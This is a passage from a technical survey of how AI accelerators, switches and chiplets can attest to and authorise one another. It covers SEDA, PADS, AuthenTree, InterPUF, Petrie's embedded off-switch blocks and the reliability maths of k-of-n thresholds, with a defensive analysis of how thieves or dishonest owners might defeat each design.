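With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find such a pair. Imamura calls this the reference-value bootstrapping problem.

The simplest solution is to keep the reference values out of the measured code. A and B could each contain the unchanging public key of a publisher they trust, and fetch signed reference values when they run. NVIDIA's published values could serve as these reference values for accelerators and switches. Imamura also cites an Amazon guide that proposes a notary service, where a measurement needs approval from k of n authorised signers. But a publisher can approve any code it likes, so the peers would depend on a central party again.

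In August 2026, Imamura proposed a solution that needs no publisher. A doesn't store B's hash. Instead, it rebuilds B's source code when it runs and computes the hash from that. This is possible because of a result that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, known as his second recursion theorem. Take any computable task f that uses a program's source code as one of its inputs. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e that carries out this task on its own source code:

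φₑ(x) = f(e, x)

Here φₑ(x) is the output of program e on input x. A later version of the theorem covers several programs at once and guarantees that each can use the source code of all the others.

In Imamura's method, A and B contain an identical block of data, which holds the instructions for both programs but not the block itself. Leaving the block out avoids an endless regress in which A contains a full copy of B, which contains a full copy of A, and so on. To rebuild B, A takes B's instructions from the block and inserts a copy of the block where B's own copy belongs. The result matches B's source code byte for byte, so its hash is the right reference value. Neither program contains a hash that would need correcting.

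Rebuilding and hashing a peer's source code took about 0.07 seconds in Imamura's tests. But most software runs in compiled form, and the measurement then covers the compiled version, so A must compile B's source code and get exactly the same bits as those B is running. This took just under 7 seconds for a very simple program on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, and would take longer for a larger program. The test produced the right reference values but did not include a full mutual attestation.

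The method also requires every program to contain the source code of all the others, which companies with proprietary software might refuse to share. An earlier scheme called MAGE shares partly computed hashes instead, but it needs special tools for each type of hardware. With Imamura's current tools, changing one program changes the hashes of all of them, so the operator has to redeploy the whole group. He shows how to limit redeployment to programs that refer to the changed one, directly or through others, but if every program checks every other, the operator still has to redeploy them all.

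### When the peers are identical

The reference-value problem is much easier if all the components run the same software. A component can request evidence about itself and use the measurement in it as the reference value for its peers. Eight accelerators with identical firmware could do this.

Accelerators and switches normally run different firmware. They could use this method only if one software image contained the code for both, with a setting that selects the role. Each component would include the setting in its signed evidence. Its peers would still need to verify that the software follows the setting, and every component would store code it never runs.

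In *SRAS*, Tian, She and Li (2024) use identical verifiers to connect organisations whose other software differs. They argue that several organisations would find it hard to agree on one shared verifier, and that it would learn sensitive details about everyone's software and hardware. In their prototype, each organisation runs its own copy of the same open-source verifier in an enclave protected by Intel SGX.

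The organisations first agree on a policy that lists acceptable hardware and software. Their verifiers then attest to one another. Each puts a hash of its public key and the policy into its signed evidence, so a verifier with altered code or a different policy will fail attestation. Each verifier then checks its own organisation's programs and signs the results, which the other organisations accept. Mutual attestation took 183 milliseconds of processing and the local checks took 197, excluding time spent waiting for evidence over the network.

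Tian and colleagues assume that the enclave's hardware is secure, but an organisation may be able to attack its own machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes attacks disclosed in 2025 that place a device between a processor and its memory. On machines with SGX, these attacks let someone with physical access extract the key that signs the evidence. A dishonest organisation could then forge evidence for its own verifier and approve any software.

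An attacker could also redirect accelerator 5's connection to a machine elsewhere that runs the same software, and the measurements would match. In Sakurai's solution, the organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate containing the unique ID of the machine's processor. A peer compares this ID with the one in the evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. The prototype works with Intel and AMD processors and an emulated Arm system, but does not cover GPUs. The method also relies on the organisation to protect its machines, so it cannot help if that organisation is the attacker.

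### How many pairs need checking

If every component checks every other, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Each of n components has n − 1 peers, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The server's twelve components form 66 pairs, and 10,000 components would form 49,995,000. Each pair needs a check in both directions, so 10,000 components would need almost 100 million checks, compared with 10,000 for a central controller.

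The second step of the flexHEG protocol avoids much of this work, because each device gets keys only for the devices it will send data to. If each of the 10,000 components exchanges data with 20 others, there are 10,000 × 20 ÷ 2 = 100,000 pairs, about 500 times fewer than if every component checked every other. Mutual attestation took 183 milliseconds in the SRAS prototype. At that speed, a component checking its peers one at a time would need about half an hour to check all 9,999 and less than 4 seconds to check 20.

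Checking only physical neighbours saves less in the example server, where 32 of the 66 pairs of accelerators and switches are connected. If the accelerators encrypt their data and the switches only pass it along, the accelerators can check just one another, which takes 28 checks. Some AI workloads require every accelerator to send data to every other, so all the accelerators count as neighbours in the protocol and checking only neighbours doesn't reduce the number of checks.

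Grouping the components is another way to reduce the number of checks. If three organisations each contributed four components and used SRAS, their three verifiers would form three pairs, with one mutual check per pair. Each verifier would then check its own four components, adding twelve local checks. But accelerator 5 would have no direct evidence about another organisation's components. Similarly, when components check only their neighbours, accelerator 5 has to rely on other components' verdicts about the rest of the system.

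## How do many peer checks become one decision?

If all twelve components of the example server check one another, they produce 132 verdicts, eleven about each component. A rule must combine these verdicts into a single decision on whether the server may run, even when some verdicts conflict or are missing.

### Why verdicts conflict

Suppose accelerator 6 accepts accelerator 5 but accelerator 7 rejects it. Accelerator 7 might have outdated reference values, or an attacker might control it. Accelerator 5 might also have changed between the two checks. The verdicts alone don't show which of these happened.

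Silence is also hard to interpret, because a component may fail to answer when it is busy, broken or cut off, or when malware is blocking the check. Ahmadi and colleagues found that some protocols count a silent device as unhealthy, while others report it separately. Counting silence as failure is cautious, but it can cause false refusals. The SIMPLE+ protocol does this, and in a formal analysis with two devices, its "healthy" results were always correct but its "unhealthy" results could be wrong. For example, an attacker who blocks a healthy device's messages can make that device look compromised.

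A compromised component can also behave differently towards different peers. If its root of trust is intact, it can't forge a clean measurement, but it can answer some peers and ignore others. It can also send false reports about other components. For example, accelerator 7 might report to accelerator 6 that switch 2 passed and to accelerator 8 that it failed. If accelerator 7 has to sign its verdicts with its own key, the other two accelerators can compare the conflicting verdicts and prove that accelerator 7 issued both. This doesn't work if all the components share one key, because nobody can then prove which component issued either verdict. A decision's threshold determines how many such components it can tolerate.

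Even with twelve favourable verdicts, the server as a whole may never have been sound. Malware could sit on accelerator 6 while accelerator 5 is being checked, then move to accelerator 5 and erase itself from accelerator 6 before accelerator 6 is checked. Both would pass. To rule this out, all the verdicts must describe the same moment. Almost none of the protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues reviewed are designed to do this, because it requires closely synchronised clocks or special hardware.

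### Who validates a measurement

Ahmadi and colleagues sort 40 protocols by who validates a measurement, meaning who compares it with its reference value. One protocol has two versions, so they list 41 entries.

| Who validates | Entries | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| A central verifier | 15 | Devices send it their measurements |
| The device itself | 10 | A protected part of the device compares its measurement with reference values that it stores or receives |
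| The device itself, then a consensus | 3 | Devices check themselves and then merge their results |
| Neighbours | 9 | Devices check those they are directly connected to |
| A jury | 1 | A group of other devices checks a suspect |

In two of the remaining three entries, the validator depends on another protocol or is unclear. In the third, a program on a blockchain validates the measurements.

The jury protocol, SADAN, guards against false accusations. Each device watches the others and can ask for a jury to check one that behaves suspiciously. If the jury finds the suspect healthy, it blames the accuser, which must be checked in the next round.

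The relying party needs a rule for the group, whoever validates the measurements. Some protocols give it a list of healthy and unhealthy devices, to which it can apply any component threshold. Others give a single result for the whole group, and all of these except BFB report the group as unhealthy if any device in it is unhealthy.

### SEDA: counting up a tree

SEDA was the first protocol for attesting a whole group of devices together. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, designed it for groups such as factory controllers and robots. An operator first gives each device a certificate for its approved software. When two devices become neighbours, each stores the other's reference value, and they agree on a secret key that only the two of them share. A check then has five steps:

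1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device, the initiator, which contacts its neighbours.
2. Each device treats the first neighbour that contacts it as its parent and then contacts its own other neighbours. The requests spread out in the shape of a tree.
3. Each device reports its measurement to its parent, along with two counts: how many devices are below it in the tree, and how many of those passed. It authenticates the report with the key it shares with the parent.
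4. The parent compares the measurement with the reference value it stored, and adds the device and its counts to its own totals.
5. The initiator signs the final totals and its own measurement, and sends them to the verifier.

For a group of s devices, the verifier accepts only if the initiator's signature and measurement are valid and

devices passed = devices counted = s − 1

The initiator is not in its own totals, so the example server should report 11 passed out of 11 counted. If accelerator 5 is at the end of a branch and fails, the totals are 10 out of 11. If it does not respond, its parent leaves it out of both totals, which gives 10 out of 10. The verifier rejects that result only because it checks the count against the expected 11.

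Ahmadi and colleagues list SEDA under self-validation. In the protocol itself, however, the parent makes the comparison, so SEDA fits better under neighbours.

SEDA's component threshold is n of n, so every device must pass. Asokan and colleagues also describe a version that reports the identity of each failed device, which would let a relying party accept a system when, say, ten of its twelve devices pass. Another version gives important devices more weight in the totals, but the weights matter only if the verifier accepts less than the full total.

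Because branches of the tree work in parallel, SEDA's running time grew only with the logarithm of the number of devices in simulations of up to a million. The group can save more work by checking a random sample. Asokan and colleagues calculate that in groups of more than 100,000 devices, checking about 9% gives a 95% confidence level with a 1% confidence interval. This estimates the share of devices that are healthy, but if only one device is compromised, a 9% sample will miss it 91% of the time.

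An attacker who extracts the keys of one device in the tree can also forge its result and the results of every device below it. Asokan and colleagues suggest that each device report to its grandparent as well as its parent, so that one compromised parent cannot change the result unnoticed. This works unless the attacker has the keys of two neighbouring devices.

### PADS: spreading the worst report

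A tree is hard to maintain if the devices move, as drones do, so *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) doesn't use one. At a scheduled moment, a protected part of every device measures the device's software and compares the result with a stored list of good values. Each device then starts a table that marks every member of the group as compromised (00), healthy (10) or unknown (11). At first, a device has a result only for itself, so it marks all the others as unknown.

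The devices repeatedly broadcast their tables to whichever devices are in range. On receiving a table, a device updates each entry to the lowest value it has seen:

new entry = min(own entry, entries received)

A report that a device is healthy replaces "unknown", and a report that it is compromised replaces either entry. Every switch in the example server connects to every accelerator, so if accelerator 5 has altered firmware, all four switches will mark it 00 after one exchange, and the other seven accelerators will do so after two. If malware on accelerator 5 blocks its messages, its entry stays at 11, and the verifier can choose to treat that as a failure.

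The verifier can then ask any healthy device for the table. When reports conflict, the worst one always takes precedence. The devices all take their measurements at the same scheduled time, so malware can't escape detection by moving between devices during the check.

Ambrosin and colleagues tested PADS only in simulation. In a network of 8,196 moving devices, 95% of them had results for 95% of the devices within reach in less than 70 seconds on average. This may be good enough for a swarm of drones, but if every component must pass, the decision has to wait for the missing results.

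The tested version uses one secret key for all the devices, and Ambrosin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who physically breaks into one device would learn it. The attacker could then report other compromised devices as healthy, although the minimum rule would override those reports once an honest report of the compromise had spread. The attacker could also falsely accuse a healthy accelerator. Under the same rule, one forged 00 would spread to every table, and no number of honest reports could reverse it in that round.

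### What carries over to AI hardware

Ahmadi and colleagues list the hardware researchers used to implement these protocols. The list includes Arduinos, Raspberry Pis and sensor boards, but no AI accelerators. SEDA's counts and PADS's minimum rule would work on any hardware, but some of the reasons for their designs don't apply to an AI server.

Small devices share secret keys because public-key signatures are slow. Asokan and colleagues estimate that on the slower of their two prototype designs, one signature would take about 57 seconds, compared with 0.048 seconds for a check based on a shared key. NVIDIA's accelerators already sign evidence with their own keys. In a version of PADS for such hardware, each component could sign its own entry, and its peers could pass the signed entry along unchanged. No component could then mark another as having passed or failed. Twelve 64-byte signatures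 would take up 768 bytes, a trivial amount for an AI server.

The server's wiring is also fixed, and its owner knows how many components it should have, so SEDA's tree would be easy to maintain. PADS's ability to cope with moving devices would be of little use.

The assumptions about attackers fit AI servers less well. The basic versions of SEDA and PADS assume that attackers can change software but can't physically tamper with devices, whereas a thief or a dishonest owner has physical access to the AI server. Sampling is also riskier. A sensor network may tolerate a few bad sensors, but one bad switch could be enough to leak an AI server's data in Protected PCIe mode.

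### AuthenTree: several chiplets judge the rest

One peer design was made with AI and high-performance processors in mind. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025), in *AuthenTree*, propose it for packages that combine chiplets from several vendors. The company that assembles such a package is its integrator, and some of the chiplets are the integrator's own. Instead of relying on a single security chiplet, AuthenTree divides the checking among several integrator chiplets:

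1. Each chiplet produces a signature, ideally from tiny physical variations in its silicon that are hard to copy. It hashes the signature so that nobody who intercepts the message can learn it.
2. The integrator chiplets check one another.
3. The ones that pass jointly authenticate the chiplets from other vendors. Each holds only a share of the secret information needed for this. They combine their shares through multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result without revealing the separate inputs.
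4. If a chiplet fails, other integrator chiplets check it again, using different routes through the package where possible.

Each session also includes a fresh nonce. A pass shows that a chiplet is the one the integrator expected, but that chiplet may still be harmful, because its vendor could have built a malicious circuit into it from the start. AuthenTree authenticates chiplets but does not provide attestation or authorisation.

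### A bad chiplet or a bad connection

The retries in step 4 are meant to avoid rejecting a good chiplet because of a bad wire. Chiplets usually sit on an interposer, a layer that contains the wiring between them. If a memory chiplet fails when integrator chiplet A checks it but passes when B and C check it by other routes, AuthenTree attributes the failure to the connection and keeps the chiplet in use. If the memory chiplet fails by every route, AuthenTree rejects it.

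The same results can have other causes, though:

| Result of the retries | AuthenTree's conclusion | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails by every route | Bad chiplet | A fault in the last stretch of wiring, which all the routes share |
| Fails by one route only | Bad connection | Someone has tampered with that route |
| Fails with one integrator chiplet only | Bad connection | That integrator chiplet is faulty or dishonest |

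The first of these alternatives limits how much the retries can help. Suppose each of three routes fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three will fail only once in a million checks. But if the routes share a final connection that fails once in a thousand checks, the system will reject a good chiplet at least that often, however many routes it tries.

The other two alternatives are security problems that AuthenTree would record as wiring faults. An engineer who then repaired or avoided the route might never look for an attacker. Tashdid and colleagues describe the procedure but report no test of how often it identifies the right cause.

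### What the synthesis results measure

Tashdid and colleagues estimated AuthenTree's overhead through synthesis, in which software converts a circuit description into logic gates and calculates their area, power use and speed. They used a library of gates for a 14-nanometre manufacturing process and added AuthenTree to five open-source chip designs. It took up about 7,000 square micrometres in each, which was 0.48% of the largest design and 2.02% of the smallest. In one of these designs, NVIDIA's AI accelerator NVDLA, AuthenTree added 1.33% to the area and 0.13% to the power.

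These figures probably cover one chiplet's hashing circuit rather than the whole system. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, lists the same five areas for the cryptographic circuit that each chiplet needs. If so, a package with 32 chiplets would need 32 times as much area, or about 0.22 square millimetres. This is still small, and chiplets that already have a hashing circuit could reuse it.

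AuthenTree's reported authentication time, under one microsecond, also seems to leave out the time integrator chiplets spend exchanging messages to combine their shares, and the second round that some chiplets need. The figure is based on a hash that takes 96 clock cycles at one billion cycles per second, or about 0.1 microseconds. In InterPUF, which uses a different form of multi-party computation, hashing takes less than 0.032 microseconds but the joint computation takes 5 to 30 microseconds for each chiplet, mostly because of the data it sends. AuthenTree's method may need to send much less data, but we can't tell from the hash time. Even 30 microseconds would hardly matter for a check that runs once at start-up.

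### A threshold that needs every share

Tashdid and colleagues write that AuthenTree requires agreement from a threshold number of integrator chiplets. This would be a verifier threshold, but they don't give a value for k. Their test suggests that k equals n. To simulate a denial-of-service attack, they left out one integrator chiplet's share and compared the resulting hash with the expected one. Leaving out any single share changed the hash, so authentication failed.

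With a real three-of-five rule, any three integrator chiplets could reach a verdict, so losing one or two would make no difference. If all five must take part, forging an approval requires all five shares, but disabling a single chiplet is enough to stop the package from working. Tashdid and colleagues count the failed authentication as a successful defence because it exposes the missing share, but it also achieves the aim of an attacker who wants to shut down the package.

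The all-of-n rule also conflicts with the retries. Rechecking a suspect chiplet with different integrator chiplets requires at least two different groups of integrators that can each reach a verdict. That is possible with a lower threshold or a separate set of shares for each group, but Tashdid and colleagues specify neither.

Their other attack tests have a similar limit. They flipped bits in a chiplet's signature and found that the hash changed drastically, but any sound use of SHA-256, the standard hash function they chose, would give this result.

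Dishonest integrator chiplets could defeat the check without altering a signature. If enough of them pooled their shares, they could reconstruct the secret the shares are meant to protect. They might also report that a counterfeit chiplet had passed, or vouch for one another when they choose the trusted group in step 2. Tashdid and colleagues did not test any of these attacks. If one company makes all the integrator chiplets to the same design, a single flaw could compromise all of them at once, and splitting the secret among them does not prevent this common-cause failure.

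### SAFE-SiP and InterPUF

The same researchers have proposed two other designs in which fewer parties make the decision. *SAFE-SiP*, their earlier design (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025), leaves the checking to a single trusted integrator chiplet, and InterPUF leaves it to a controller in the interposer.

| | SAFE-SiP | AuthenTree | InterPUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the chiplets | One integrator chiplet | Several integrator chiplets | A controller in the interposer |
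| Rule | A mismatch disables the chiplet | Every share must be present | Left open, with a quorum of chiplets as an example |
| Extra area | 3.05% on average | 0.48 to 2.02% | 0.05 to 0.23% for the wiring, plus 0.48 to 2.02% per chiplet |
| Reported time | About 1 microsecond | Under 1 microsecond | 5 to 30 microseconds per chiplet |
| How it finds wiring faults | No separate check | Retries by other routes | Checks the wiring first |

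SAFE-SiP protects the vendors' secrets more than it distributes trust. Each chiplet scrambles its signature before sending it, so the integrator can check the signature without learning it and can't use it to make counterfeits. But the result depends on the one chiplet that does the checking. Tashdid and colleagues call the design "zero-trust", although they also call this chiplet trusted.

They combine the scrambled signatures of four chiplets into a single hash:

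H = Hash(G(S₁), G(S₂), G(S₃), G(S₄))

Here S₁ is the first chiplet's signature and G(S₁) is its scrambled form. If any of the four changes, H no longer matches the stored value. But H alone can't show which one changed, so disabling only the bad chiplet requires a separate result for each.

In InterPUF, one controller makes the decision, although the scheme is described as "distributed" and its measurements come from all over the package. The controller runs a joint computation with each chiplet, in turn or in parallel, gets a yes or no for each, and applies a policy to these answers. Tashdid and colleagues give a quorum as an example of such a policy but don't specify its size. This quorum would be a component threshold, unlike the verifier threshold in AuthenTree.

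InterPUF's main advantage is that it checks the wiring before the chiplets. The controller sends signals along two similar routes and records which arrives first. Tiny manufacturing variations decide the winner, so the results of many races form a fingerprint of the interposer. One race takes about two billionths of a second, which leaves time for many repeats.

To look for tampering, the controller sets both routes to their slower configuration, then speeds up the losing route one stage at a time until it wins, and records how many stages this took. Routes of the same design should need similar numbers of stages. If most need three or four and one needs nine, something on that route, such as a hidden circuit or a detour, is probably adding delay. The controller can therefore find a suspect connection without relying on any chiplet's answer.

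Tashdid and colleagues have not yet built InterPUF in hardware. In their simulations, repeated races gave the same result about 98% of the time, and the design uses majority votes to correct the rest. They did not report a simulation with a deliberately altered route, which would have tested whether the controller can distinguish tampering from ordinary variation.

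## Can each part enforce authorisation on its own?

In the designs described so far, a controller or a group of peers combines the verdicts before the system acts on them. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, each of the thousands of security blocks in a chip acts on its own licence, without comparing results or counting votes.

Petrie's earlier licensing design needs only new firmware, and he estimated that existing chips could support it within a year. But it relies on the chip's existing security hardware to guard everything, so a successful physical attack at one point could unlock the whole chip. He designed the blocks to remove that weak point.

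Nobody has reported building these embedded off-switches. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes them as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie* page lists building hardware off-switches among his current projects. The closest to a prototype may be a single kill switch that Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, wrote and verified in circuit-level code for two GPU designs. It disables or slows the GPU when an authenticated message arrives, so it fails open, whereas Petrie's blocks fail closed.

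### One block from power-on to halt

One of Petrie's examples is a block that routes data inside the chip, sending it left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. Suppose accelerator 5 contains such a block:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so it routes nothing.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number as its nonce.
3. Another circuit on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
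4. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The result is a licence for that nonce only.
5. The block checks the signature with the authoriser's public key, which is part of the block's wiring, and checks that the licence matches its current nonce.
6. If the licence is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
7. Every operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops routing data until it receives another valid licence.

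The circuit that collects the nonces doesn't need to be secure, because it could lose a licence but not forge one. The block stores only a public key, so there is no secret for an attacker to extract.

Accelerator 5 loses all its allowances when it loses power, whether a thief unplugs it to move it or its lawful owner has a power cut. But each allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so a licence meant to last a day could last for months on a chip that stays powered but idle.

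If a nonce repeated, an old licence would work again. Petrie estimates the risk by assuming 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences per block per day for five years. That gives 3.65 trillion licences, but he prints 36 trillion, which would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible nonces. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁵. An attacker would do better to tamper with the random number generator so that it repeats nonces. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to make this harder.

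### What 10,000 blocks would cost

Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block. NVIDIA (2022) gives the H100 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use:

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5%

NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, which would reduce the share to about 0.12%. The blocks would take up a similar share of the chip's area if they were about as densely packed as the rest of the chip.

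Most of each block would be the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie's estimate for this circuit comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a processor that fits the necessary arithmetic into the area of 8,958 simple logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors at four per gate. That processor uses 163-bit numbers, and breaking a key of that size takes roughly 2⁸⁰ steps, but US federal standards require at least 2¹¹² for new signatures. A stronger version would be larger, but even blocks three times the size would take up only 1.5% of an H100.

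Communication could be more of a burden. Petrie estimates the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, they would total 160 kilobytes at each renewal. He expects that some owners of data centres with no outside connection may object, because a chip could leak data through its nonces. An owner can't easily tell a random number from an encrypted secret. The authoriser would also have to sign every nonce. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, that is about 231,000 signatures per second.

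The blocks also can't be added to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become widespread enough.

### How many blocks an attacker must defeat

Petrie writes in his introduction that an attacker would have to get around every block without damaging the chip, but later says that disabling a majority would be enough. The design has no explicit threshold, so how many blocks an attacker must get around depends on the chip's layout, especially on whether work can be routed around halted parts.

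If every calculation needs every block, the attacker must defeat all 10,000. But much of an AI accelerator consists of copies of the same processing unit, and the chip can work without some of them. NVIDIA's full Hopper design has 144 of these units, while H100 products use 132 or 114. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an older NVIDIA accelerator and found that disabling processing units slowed nearly every workload they tested. An attacker might therefore unlock only some units and accept a slower chip.

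Leaving the other blocks halted would not be enough, because a halted block could make its unit return wrong answers. The attacker would also need to stop the chip from sending work to those units. Other parts, such as the main cache and the connections between units, serve the whole chip and are much harder to avoid. In Ma and Forzani's simulation, making the main cache respond eight times more slowly cut performance by 80% while a language model was generating its answer.

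Suppose a chip has 3,400 blocks on these shared parts and 50 in each of its 132 processing units, for a total of 10,000. To use u units, an attacker must defeat:

3,400 + 50u blocks

An attacker must get past 3,450 blocks to use one unit, 6,700 to use half the units, and all 10,000 to use the full chip. So "a majority" fits an attacker who wants half the chip's speed, and "every single block" fits one who wants full speed.

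The difference matters for physical attacks, such as rewiring blocks with a focused ion beam, which can cut and add tiny connections. Petrie notes that the most common of these tools are too coarse for the latest chips, and he would put each block's security circuits right next to the circuits they control, so that a slip damages the chip. If a better tool made each edit succeed 99.9% of the time, an attacker would complete all 10,000 edits on about one chip in 22,000, but 3,450 edits on about one in 32. Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and either success rate would make that very expensive.

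The chip is only as secure as the least guarded set of paths that can do useful work, so the total number of blocks is little help if the designers leave a path unguarded. An attacker could then rewrite a workload to use only that path, without defeating any blocks. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to make sure that several blocks control every path.

### When a block refuses by mistake

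The lawful owner needs the same blocks to work. If all 10,000 must accept their licences, and each wrongly refuses with independent probability q, the chance that the chip runs is:

(1 − q)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

| Chance that one block wrongly refuses | One chip runs | All eight accelerators in the server run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 44.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 99.2% |

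The practical effect of these percentages depends on whether the faults are permanent or temporary. With permanent manufacturing faults, a rate of one in a million would make 1% of chips unusable, and the manufacturer could find most of them before sale. With temporary faults that can occur at any renewal, a chip renewed twice a day would stop about once every 50 days at the same rate, and about once every five days at one in 100,000.

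Retries can fix most temporary faults if each block requests a new licence well before its allowance runs out. At a failure rate of one in 100,000 per request, the probability of two independent failures in a row is one in 10 billion per block, so the whole chip would stop about once in a million renewals.

Retries help much less if many blocks fail together. All the blocks depend on the circuit that collects their nonces, so if it breaks, the whole chip stops when the allowances run out. Petrie also suggests detectors that reset a block's allowance if they sense voltage tampering. An ordinary disturbance in the power supply might then reset thousands of blocks at once, and a saboteur could cause such a disturbance.

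Designers could make the chip more reliable by letting it switch off any processing unit with a faulty block and carry on with the others. But an attacker could use the same ability to route work around halted blocks.

### Why the blocks should not all be the same

Thousands of blocks help most against attacks that must defeat them one at a time. If all the blocks share one design, an attacker could use a single flaw to defeat them all, as with AuthenTree's integrator chiplets. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs that rely on different things.

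| Design | What it does without | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Main design | Secrets stored on the chip | Random numbers and public-key signatures |
| Licence counter | Random numbers | A unique ID for each block, and permanent memory to count used licences |
| Secret key | Public-key signatures | Random numbers and a key shared with the authoriser |
| Secret bits | All cryptography | Random numbers and 10,000 secret bits shared with the authoriser |

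Suppose each design has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker bypass it. The attacker's chance of unlocking the chip this way falls from 10% with one design to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, with four, if the flaws are independent and every path contains all four designs. Every path needs all four because, if each design had its own region of the chip, an attacker who broke one might be able to run work in that region alone.

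Diversity also makes false refusals more likely. If each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that stops it from accepting valid licences, one design would disable the chip 1% of the time, but four would do so 3.9% of the time.

Some of the alternatives would also need more space. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the main design's signatures, so Petrie wants some blocks to use quantum-resistant methods. *Accelerating SLH-DSA* describes hardware for one such method that takes up the area of 63,000 to 155,000 gates, about 7 to 17 times Petrie's estimate for his signature circuit. A thousand copies would use 0.3% to 0.8% of an H100's transistors. That hardware can also create signatures, which a security block doesn't need to do, so a smaller version might be enough.

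The design without cryptography is probably weaker than Petrie suggests. Its nonce selects 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain those 50. He estimates that five years of licences would reveal up to half of the secret bits. An attacker who had recorded all those licences could know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request, leaving 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible answers. At one guess per second, trying them all would take about a year.

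However, some requests would contain more known bits than others. If the attacker could restart the block to get a new request every second, about one request in 2,100 would contain at least 37 known bits, so finding one would take about 36 minutes on average. Trying every combination of the 13 remaining bits would take less than two and a half hours, unless a wrong guess triggered a new request. The design would need a limit on restarts or wrong guesses.

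### Every block trusts the same authoriser

Each block checks its own licence, but the authoriser decides who should use the chip. If the authoriser approves the wrong person, all 10,000 blocks will still accept the licences, because the licences are valid. The blocks don't check the chip's firmware, owner or location.

In the main design, the authoriser may not know which chip it is approving, because a random nonce doesn't identify the block that generated it. A lawful customer could therefore submit nonces from the stolen accelerator 5 and send the licences back to the thief. The authoriser could limit each customer to enough licences for the chips they own, but a customer with idle chips would still have spare licences.

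Mixing in other designs could close this gap. The counter design's nonce includes the block's ID, so a licence for one block won't work on any other. The authoriser could look up which chip each ID belongs to and refuse licences for chips reported stolen. Even if all the other blocks on accelerator 5 received licences, the blocks with IDs would stay halted.

A stolen signing key would be harder to deal with. Anyone who had it could sign licences for every block that uses the matching public key. Petrie suggests using a signer threshold, and giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage. But his design also builds the public key into the wiring so that nobody can change it. The manufacturer therefore couldn't replace the key on chips already sold, and the affected blocks would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips lasted.

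Separate authorisers for different block designs would provide some protection. One could sign licences for the main design, while another held the secret keys for a second design. If someone stole the first authoriser's key, the chip would still be full of halted blocks. But each authoriser could also shut the chip down by refusing to issue licences.

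## How does a k-of-n rule work, and how is k chosen?

Petrie's security blocks each act on their own licence, but the other designs have to turn many results into one decision. The simplest way is to count. Give each component a score x, which is 1 if the component is authorised and 0 if it isn't. The system may run if

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ k

With k = n, every component must pass. With k = 1, a single pass is enough.

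Reliability engineers use the same rule for machines with spare parts. *Tables of Component Reliability for Binomial Redundancy Applications* (Bien, 1969), prepared for NASA, works out the rule's consequences. Its example is a spacecraft radiator with several hundred sealed chambers, which keeps working after meteoroids puncture some of them. The arithmetic is the same, but an unauthorised accelerator might attack the rest of the server, whereas a punctured chamber does no further harm, and this difference affects the choice of k.

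### The chance that enough components pass

Suppose that all twelve components of the example server are authorised, but each check has a 1% chance of false refusal. Each component then passes with probability p = 0.99. If the refusals are independent, the chance that at least k of n components pass is

P = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = k to x = n

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x components from n, and each term is the chance that exactly x of them pass. For an eleven-of-twelve rule, the sum has two terms:

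0.99¹² + 12 × 0.99¹¹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.8864 + 0.1074 = 0.9938

A ten-of-twelve rule adds a third term, 66 × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.01², or about 0.0060.

| Rule | Chance that the server starts | Failed starts | Highest false refusal rate for a 99% chance of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 88.6% | 1 in 9 | 0.08% |
| 11 of 12 | 99.4% | 1 in 162 | 1.3% |
| 10 of 12 | 99.98% | 1 in 4,900 | 3.9% |

The last column gives the reliability each part needs for the whole system to reach a given target, which is what Bien wanted to know. His tables also show that, with the same proportion of spares, a larger system can reach the target with less reliable parts. To reach 99%, a nine-of-ten rule needs parts that work 98.4% of the time, but a 900-of-1,000 rule needs only 92.0%.

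In a large AI system such as a Vera Rubin rack, which has 108 processors and GPUs, tolerating a few refusals makes a large difference. At a false refusal rate of 0.1%, allowing two refusals instead of none would raise the rack's chance of starting from 89.8% to 99.98%.

### What a lower threshold lets in

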